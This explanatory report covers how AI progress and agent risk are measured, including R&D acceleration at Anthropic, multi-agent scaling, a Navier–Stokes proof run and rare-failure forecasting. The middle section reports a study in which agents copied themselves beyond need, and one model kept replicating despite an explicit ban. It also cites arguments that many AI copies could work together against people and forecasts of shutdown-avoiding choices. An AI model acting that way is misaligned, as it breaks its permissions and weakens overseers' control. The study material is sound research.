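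Fixing the task also stops participants from switching to work that suits AI, which is one reason why gains in speed and value differ in surveys. But the result covers a single task with a number to optimise, the kind of work that models do best. It also compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. Reaching the same result in about half the time also doesn't mean that participants would have produced a script twice as good by the end of the day, because each further improvement to a program tends to be harder to find. The pilot's method is more valuable than its 1.8 figure. If METR repeats it on varied tasks, including ones that need judgment, the results would be direct evidence of whether each new model speeds up the research behind the next.

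### Measuring a whole company

An individual's uplift doesn't show how much faster a company improves its models. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of a week may still have to wait for computing power, and ten quick experiments may yield nothing. METR tried to measure the combined effect at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the study for more than eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict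 reviewed this person's work.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the choice of method, and other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

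Anthropic's newer internal models make it less plausible that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that someone who looked only at public models could argue that it did. However, METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

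METR judges overall, partly from evidence it can't publish, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

METR also had to work out how much of this acceleration was due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Another researcher suggested that AI might have this effect by letting people try far more experiments, including some they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. This fits the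 example of the researcher whose coding gets faster. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though staff saw "signs of life".

In informal Slack polls that Anthropic's staff answered with emoji, the average respondent reported being about 12 times as fast with the best internal model. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold uplift needed to double progress. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Given METR's own experience with self-reports, the match may well be a coincidence.

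Cotra reasonably concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its new threshold, but the published figures don't settle it. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the rate to 1.8 times, slightly below the threshold of two. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, while METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of that time, which makes the later increase look larger. These differences are well within the uncertainty of the estimate, so the true figure could easily be above or below two.

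Anthropic's own statements also place it close to the threshold. In a public report of August 2026, it estimated that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

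Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. The concern is legitimate, since the threshold is partly meant to guard against a faster race. But a threshold based on a company's internal rate of progress is harder for outsiders to check than one based on a model's abilities, which they can test themselves once they have access.

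A rate also takes time to measure. A company can test whether a model can do a junior researcher's work before putting it to use, but it can observe a year of faster progress only as the year passes. A sensible policy would probably use both, with ability tests as an early warning and the measured rate as a check on those tests.

### Insiders and apprentices

Companies also compare an agent to an employee when deciding how much to trust it at work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, The Next Web reported. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

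This is good advice because it doesn't depend on knowing what the agent is like inside. Companies limit what an accountant can access, log payments and require a second signature on large ones, even if they believe the accountant is honest. The same measures work on an agent whose motives nobody can assess. They are especially useful because models predict their own behaviour poorly. Being able to stop an agent also matters, because it limits the damage whether the cause is a misunderstanding, an attacker's instructions or something worse.

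Other parts of managing insiders carry over less well to agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider assessing an agent like an apprentice, who starts under close supervision and earns more freedom with a good record. They note that an agent, unlike an apprentice, can't be sanctioned, so the company has to rely on the record alone.

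That record is also weaker evidence, because a few successes show less about an agent than about a person. Reid and colleagues point out that agents are far better at some tasks than others, that a small change in wording can disrupt their work, and that they can lose track of a long task. A company may also replace the underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name and permissions, even though the previous model produced the good record. An employer wouldn't let a new apprentice work unsupervised just because the last one did well, and the same caution should apply to a new model.

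Who can stop an agent depends on whose agent it is. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs from shared platforms and the open internet. Within one organisation, a manager can in principle stop every agent. On a shared platform, each company can stop only its own agents and needs agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be nobody to ask to stop an agent. Comparing an agent to an employee is therefore most useful inside a single company, though even there a team of agents can fail in ways that supervising each one separately won't reveal.

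### An ability that no job requires

An AI agent may be able to copy itself, and one that could spread to other machines without permission would be hard to stop. Human employees can't copy themselves, so comparing an agent with a junior researcher or a research engineer would not reveal this ability, and developers have to test for it separately.

Earlier tests mostly told an agent to replicate, or set it the component tasks, and measured whether it succeeded. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves too much without such an instruction. Zhang and colleagues put 21 models in charge of a simulated online service on a cluster of computers. In one scenario, demand rises and the service slows down. The agent can legitimately fix this by adding copies of itself, as long as it adds no more than the job needs. The researchers ran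 each model ten times per scenario and recorded whether it replicated and how often it made too many copies.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both replicated successfully in all ten runs of this scenario, so a test of ability alone would have given them the same score. But Claude made 20 copies in total and never exceeded what the task required, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it every time. Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure.

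That conclusion is stronger than the scenario justifies. The agents had permission to run the service, and adding copies is a routine part of such work, so a model that adds too many may be bad at judging how many it needs. This is wasteful and could disrupt other services, but it is very different from escaping the developer's control. The models are also old, and ten runs can't rule out rare behaviour.

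In a variation on the experiment, Zhang and colleagues explicitly forbade the agents from using the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the goal of fixing the service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in 20% of runs, down from 90%. Claude Sonnet 4, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, still replicated in every run. It made no more copies than the task needed, so its overuse rate remained zero even though it broke the rule every time.

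## What running many agents adds to capability

A company with one capable agent can run ten thousand copies of it. It can have every copy try the same task and keep the best result. The copies can also split a task between them, or search for a solution together, each building on what the others have found. GDPval and METR's time horizons measure the performance of an agent working alone, so they don't capture what running many copies adds.

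### Repeated attempts

If an agent has a chance *p* of completing a task in one attempt, it has a chance 1 − *p* of failing. When *k* attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that succeeds 2% of the time looks useless, but with 200 attempts it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

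This works only if the agent has some chance of succeeding at the task, and an average score doesn't show whether it does. Suppose agents A and B both average 2% on a benchmark. A has a 2% chance on every task, while B has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per task | Tasks that agent A solves | Tasks that agent B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
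| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

The two agents still look alike after ten attempts, but Agent B then levels off and never passes 50%, however many more attempts it makes. Copies of one model share the same faults, so a task that is impossible for one copy is likely to be impossible for all of them.

Distinguishing tasks an agent can't do from tasks it rarely completes requires a success rate for each task, and measuring a low rate takes many runs. METR's usual six runs are too few, because an agent with a 4% chance of success would fail all six 78% of the time.

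When testers do have many runs, they usually estimate pass@*k* by counting. If *c* of *n* runs on a task succeeded, the estimate is the chance that a random choice of *k* of those runs includes at least one success:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With one success in ten runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the earlier formula would give 41%, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

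### Finding the attempt that worked

A high pass@*k* means that at least one of *k* attempts is probably correct. Finding it requires a verifier, which is a person or program that can distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones. A proof checker does this easily for mathematics. For a legal memo or a market analysis, the verifier is usually an expert with limited time.

Relying on experts to review every attempt quickly becomes impractical. An agent with a 2% success rate makes 50 attempts, on average, for each good one. At the pace of GDPval's experts, reviewing 50 deliverables would take about 91 hours, while doing the job from scratch would take less than seven.

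A verifier that is easy to run but makes mistakes causes a different problem. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs, 20 of them correct, and a test suite passes every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. The suite accepts 49 wrong programs along with the 20 correct ones, so about 71% of the accepted programs are wrong. More attempts don't improve this proportion, but a stricter suite does. If the suite passed only one in 1,000 wrong programs, about 5% of the accepted programs would be wrong. With the original suite, 200 attempts at a task the agent can't do at all will almost certainly produce at least one program that passes. Ordinary software tests are often too weak to check this many attempts reliably, as the maintainers' reviews of agent fixes showed.

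### People and agents on equal time

METR's RE-Bench (2024) is an early comparison of people and agents that allowed both to make repeated attempts. It has seven open-ended research engineering tasks, such as making a GPU program run faster, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. A program scores each solution by how far it improves on the starting point, so the best attempt is easy to identify. METR gave people and agents the same total time, which an agent could split into many short runs, and counted the best score.

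With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The 32-hour budget covered several attempts by different people, so the human lead came partly from variety among experts. The agents had less to gain from repeated runs, although one run produced a faster GPU program than any of the experts wrote.

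Those agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now two years old, so the point at which people overtook them is weak evidence about current models. But the results still show that an evaluator's conclusion can depend on the time budget. Agents would have seemed far better than experts at this work if tested only with the two-hour budget, and far worse if tested only with the 32-hour budget.

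### Dividing a task

Splitting a task among agents can save time and let them cover more ground, but they spend some of their effort on coordination. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a Claude Opus 4 agent plans a search and gives parts of it to several Claude Sonnet 4 agents. This system did about 90% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent.

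The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent it resembled most. Some of its advantage probably came from the extra tokens, since Anthropic found that token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. So the result doesn't show that four agents do better than one agent given four times as many tokens, though a customer who only wants the best answer may not care.

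To isolate the effect of teamwork, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams and single agents the same prompts, tools and total number of steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
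- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, agents discuss the problem with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets agents talk to one another.

The best kind of team, and whether any team helped, depended heavily on the work:

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
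|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

On PlanCraft, the independent team scored 17.0%, which was 70% below the single agent's score. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, every kind of team scored 2% to 15% lower than a single agent. But Kim and colleagues used only 20 of its tasks for each combination, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

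The logs help explain the extremes. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, by contrast, a single agent read news and company filings one after another and ran out of steps before it had covered enough, while a team could read them in parallel.

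Kim and colleagues also report that using a team tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve and coordination still adds overhead. On WorkBench, however, the decentralised team did slightly better even though the single agent was well above 45%. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. More capable agents might coordinate better, but single agents would also exceed 45% on more tasks.

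The study also reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not how many more mistakes the teams made. The teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. A coordinator that checks the work does seem to help, but much less than the amplification figures suggest. The independent teams also had no verifier to pick out the best output, so their poor results are not evidence against repeated attempts.

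Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, finds a similar pattern across other studies, with gains in broad searches but none in focused coding. Cursor's swarm did build a working browser, but a browser has many parts that agents can write separately, whereas a SWE-bench task is one bug with one fix. Meiklejohn also points out that most of these benchmarks were designed for single agents and don't measure duplicated work, coordination overhead or what happens when one agent gets stuck.

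### Why order matters

Some work can't be divided among agents because each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and two of those hours are steps that must happen in order. If *n* agents split the other eight hours perfectly, the job takes 2 + 8/*n* hours. Ten agents finish in 2.8 hours and a thousand in just over two, and adding a million more saves less than a minute.

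Real teams do worse than this, because dividing the work also leaves each agent with less information about the task. A single agent can see the whole history of its work, up to the limit of its memory. When it hands a step to another agent, it has to summarize that history in a message and may leave out something important. Meanwhile, other agents are changing the files or the plan, so the agents' understandings of the task increasingly differ.

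The number of pairs of agents that could communicate also grows much faster than the team. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and nearly 50 million for 10,000. Fred Brooks made this point about programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies the idea to agents that build web applications. It attributes the limits that earlier studies found to coordination overhead, redundant outputs and a lack of diversity.

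Dependent steps are less of an obstacle if agents can check each one. Suppose a proof has five steps, and an agent gets each right half the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5^5), and if ten agents each attempt the whole proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 27%. If they can verify single steps, all ten can work on the first step, adopt a correct version and move on together. At least one of them gets a given step right 99.9% of the time, so they complete the proof 99.5% of the time, with at most the same amount of work.

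This is the advantage of a search in which agents build on one another's results. The example makes such a search look easier than it is, because the agents start with a list of the right steps. In research, most of the problem is finding those steps, and a correct lemma may turn out not to help with the proof.

### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI combined repeated attempts, division of labour and shared search to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a singularity. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity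 when a smooth outside force acts on it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest account of the run. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try a new internal model, which had been in training since 28 August, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could message only agents in their own group.

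The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B assert that the flow stays smooth, and C and D assert that it can break down. OpenAI gave the versions to separate groups of agents, so some looked for a proof while others looked for a counterexample. It also set problems it expected to be easier, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion). Nearly 100 agents worked on this problem for about 50 hours and, to the researchers' surprise, found a blowup with no outside force.

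OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The group that found the proof had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once.

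The agents reached their result on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Lean confirmed that the proof is valid. People still had to make sure that the formal statement was the Millennium problem and not something easier, but reading one statement is far less work than reading the proof.

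"10,000 agents for 88 hours" somewhat overstates the main effort. OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result, which took about 50 hours, so that left at most about 38 hours. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent if 10,000 agents shared them equally. That many agents form nearly 50 million pairs, so most pairs can never have exchanged a message directly. The agents must have spent most of their effort on mathematics rather than on talking to one another.

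OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, quotes the company's total of about 300 billion output tokens for all the problems. Willison calculates that they would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual spending depends on the running costs of a model it doesn't sell.

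### The new model or the number of agents

The run shows that this system could solve the problem, and a single success with a checked proof is enough for that. It doesn't show how much the 10,000 agents contributed, because the model was new as well. OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. To separate the two effects, one would have to vary the model and the number of agents independently, and OpenAI has reported only part of that comparison:

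| | One agent or a small group | About 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | Not reported |
| New internal model | Solved the Euler problem with nearly 100 agents; no separate Navier–Stokes result reported | Solved Navier–Stokes |

The Euler result suggests that the model mattered a great deal, since about a hundredth as many agents solved a major open problem. But OpenAI had expected that problem to be easier than Navier–Stokes. Nothing published so far shows whether 100 agents would also have solved Navier–Stokes with another week, or whether the extra agents found the right approach. If GPT-6 Astra had no chance of finding a crucial step, 10,000 copies of it would have failed like agent B in the earlier example.

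During the run, OpenAI also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model, supplied the Euler solution and moved agents to the problem that looked most promising. Mathematicians were directing the agents, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes. OpenAI hasn't said how the 10,000 agents in the successful group divided the work, how many of them contributed to the proof, or whether they had specialised roles. An evaluator therefore can't tell which parts of the arrangement are worth copying.

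Credit for the work is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, making heavy use of Claude and Codex. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the agents had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method, although their Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

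OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It said in its announcement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. Live Science later reported OpenAI's position that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If training data had contained part of the approach, the proof would be just as valid, but the run would be weaker evidence of what the agents could discover by themselves. Even the rumour helped OpenAI, because it indicated that these problems might be within reach.

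METR's time horizon is a poor measure of this achievement. It relies on how long a task took people who completed it, and nobody had completed this one, although the question dates back to Jean Leray's work in 1934. Running more agents also wouldn't by itself lengthen the horizon, since METR doesn't count parallel work as one long task.

### How many agents the hardware can run

Ten thousand agents is a small number compared with what the world's AI chips could support. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this a central point of the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it for a day, so whoever has just trained a model already owns the hardware to run a huge number of copies. The number is

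*N* = *C* / (*r* × *T*)

- *N* is the number of copies.
- *C* is the computation that went into training.
- *r* is the computation that one copy uses per second.
- *T* is how long the copies run, in seconds.

If training takes 10^30 operations and a copy needs 10^14 operations a second, the computation used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million copies for the first human-level AI. He argued that a population of that size could be dangerous if the copies worked together against people, even if none of them were smarter than a person. A test that compares one agent with one employee would not reveal that risk.

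The estimate depends heavily on how much each copy costs to run. *Counting AGIs* notes that if human-level AI were so expensive that only a few copies could run, the world would barely change at first. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

Epoch AI has estimated how many agents could run at once on the chips that manufacturers are expected to produce. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from projected shipments for 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. They work out how many advanced chips this memory allows and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

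With the most capable models, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can run for all 168 hours of a week and an employee works about 40, so this would take roughly 33 million to 170 million agents running at once. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

These figures are an upper limit on what the hardware could supply, because companies also need chips for training and experiments. If only 20% of the computing power ran agents for customers, which is the share Li and Bye use to estimate revenue, the top models would supply as many hours of work as 28 million to 140 million employees. Hours are also a poor measure of output, because reviewing the agents' work may take up much of the time they save.

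In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The figures differ because the capacity estimate uses an index, introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Agents with long histories put heavy demands on both, and newer chips have improved at these faster than at arithmetic. The growth in capacity doesn't necessarily mean 4.6 times as many agents, since companies may use it to run larger models or to let each agent think for longer.

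It is uncertain whether there will be enough work for all the agents that could be run. Li and Bye warn that demand may not keep up, leaving the industry with a glut of agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns instead of a capacity shortage that would raise the price of the best models, especially for agents with long histories. Both could happen at different times. In a shortage, the number of agents a company could afford would matter more than the number the world's chips could run.

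### What extra agents can't supply

A large population of agents would still need new information, and some of it arrives slowly. A million agents that study the same medical records can't learn what the records leave out. They can plan a clinical trial in minutes, but the patients still have to take the drug for months. In AI research, the slow part is often an experiment that occupies thousands of chips, which the agents also need to run.

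Extra researchers can also duplicate one another's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with ordinary production. A factory that doubles all its inputs can always make twice as many goods by repeating what it already does, but a laboratory that doubles its inputs may end up with two teams writing the same paper. The second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. OpenAI tried to avoid this by pushing its groups towards different approaches, which helps as long as there are enough promising approaches for all of them.

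Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers how far extra AI researchers could speed up progress in AI software if computing power stayed fixed. It uses the same kind of formula as METR's model of a researcher's uplift. If labour and computing power have equal weight, it looks like this:

*P* = [½ × *K*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

- *P* is the pace of progress, with today's pace as 1.
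- *K* is computing power for experiments, with today's amount as 1.
- *L* is research labour, again with today's amount as 1.
- *ρ* (rho) sets how easily labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve.

With *ρ* = −0.2 and computing power held at 1, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast. A thousand times as much makes it about ten times as fast, and a million times as much about 24 times. With unlimited labour, the pace can't exceed 32 (2^5) times today's, which agrees with Forethought's ceiling of about 30. If *ρ* were −1, the ceiling would be twice today's pace.

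Nobody knows the right value for AI research, and it is hard to estimate from past data because no laboratory has ever multiplied its number of researchers by a million. The formula also treats labour as a single quantity, but better researchers might design experiments that need less computing power. The bottleneck argument is therefore good evidence that progress won't rise in proportion to the number of agents, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will be small. A thirtyfold speed-up would fit a decade of software progress into four months.

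Checking may be the tighter limit in work that has no automatic checker like Lean. At GPT-5's speed on GDPval, one agent working continuously would keep at least 22 experts busy with reviews. AI reviewers could do some of the reviewing, but they also make mistakes, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did.

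## How failures change at volume and speed

A company that runs an agent a million times a day will see failures that are too rare to turn up in testing. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's files in one run out of 100,000. The chance that a test of 1,000 runs contains no deletion is

(1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 99%

so the agent will almost certainly pass. At a million runs a day, it will then delete files about ten times a day.

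An agent that deletes a customer's files once in every 100,000 runs will do so about ten times a day at a million runs a day. An employee with the same failure rate who completes 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, would do so about once in 20 years, and an employer could reasonably ignore the risk. A firm with 50,000 such employees would also have about ten deletions a day, but it would have hired them over many years and discovered the problem while it was smaller. An agent can go from a 1,000-run test to a million runs a day overnight.

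If none of *n* runs fails, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After a thousand runs without a failure, the rate could therefore still be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. The company would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. At about $1.84 per run, the average price Kapoor and Stroebl paid for their agent runs, that would cost roughly $550,000.

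### Forecasting from near misses

Measuring how close the agent came to failing takes fewer resources. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that a model behaves badly each time it receives a given query, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A harmful request that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but it would probably look safe in an ordinary test.

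Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. The method uses the worst queries in a small test to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

- 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
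- *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line.

Extending the line to a larger *n* gives the forecast. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst has 1%. If the queries between them lie on the same line, the forecast is about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of queries can forecast the risk at a much larger volume, using older versions of Claude and requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, including some of only 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts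 must have been very wrong, though mostly about tiny probabilities.

The method forecast too low a figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Accuracy to within a factor of ten may be enough to show that a behaviour needs more investigation, but it isn't enough to predict whether a company will see ten incidents a day or a hundred.

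Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model, given two written answers, would pick the one that involved seeking power, avoiding being shut down or copying itself elsewhere. They varied the background instructions that set the model up as, say, a sales or medical assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the answers a model picks are a poor guide to what an agent does.

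For agents, the method has two further problems. The first is that it needs many runs. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a particular output from the model without generating it. An agent's action may come after a hundred steps, so a tester would have to estimate its probability by repeating the whole task many times. Running each of 1,000 tasks a hundred times takes 100,000 runs, a third of the number that would probably reveal the deletion directly. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by dropping queries that are clearly not among the worst.

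The other problem is that Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. But real users find new uses for an agent, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The study also covered increases of at most a thousandfold, which an agent that runs a million times a day exceeds on its second day. The forecasts would be more useful if a company kept updating them with data from actual use, as Jones and colleagues also propose.

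### Shared blind spots

A company that can't find every fault in advance may add reviewers to catch the faults later. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of faults. If their errors are independent, three reviewers all miss the same fault only 0.0125% of the time (0.05³). Now suppose that four of those five percentage points come from a blind spot they all share, such as a kind of fault that none of them recognises:

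| Reviewers | Faults that all of them miss, if errors are independent | Faults that all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 4.01% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 4.0001% |

Out of 10,000 faults, the independent reviewers let through one or two, and those with the blind spot let through 400. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would not noticeably reduce the 400.

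*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 12.7% and 33% of the time.

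Pairs of models from the same company tended to agree more, so a second model from another company should make a somewhat better reviewer. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

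These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question, so they can't replace the 4% in the example. Better models also make fewer mistakes in total, and some of the remaining agreement may come from questions whose answer key is wrong.

Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, less accurate models scored higher than they deserved, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own counted as correct. The effect was especially large for models from the same company as the grader. A copy of the agent that did the work is therefore likely to be a poor reviewer, even if it is the most accurate model available.

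In a simulation of hiring, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% received no interview. Competent human recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants, so shared errors can't explain all of the difference. But an applicant whom the models underrate has few other firms to turn to.

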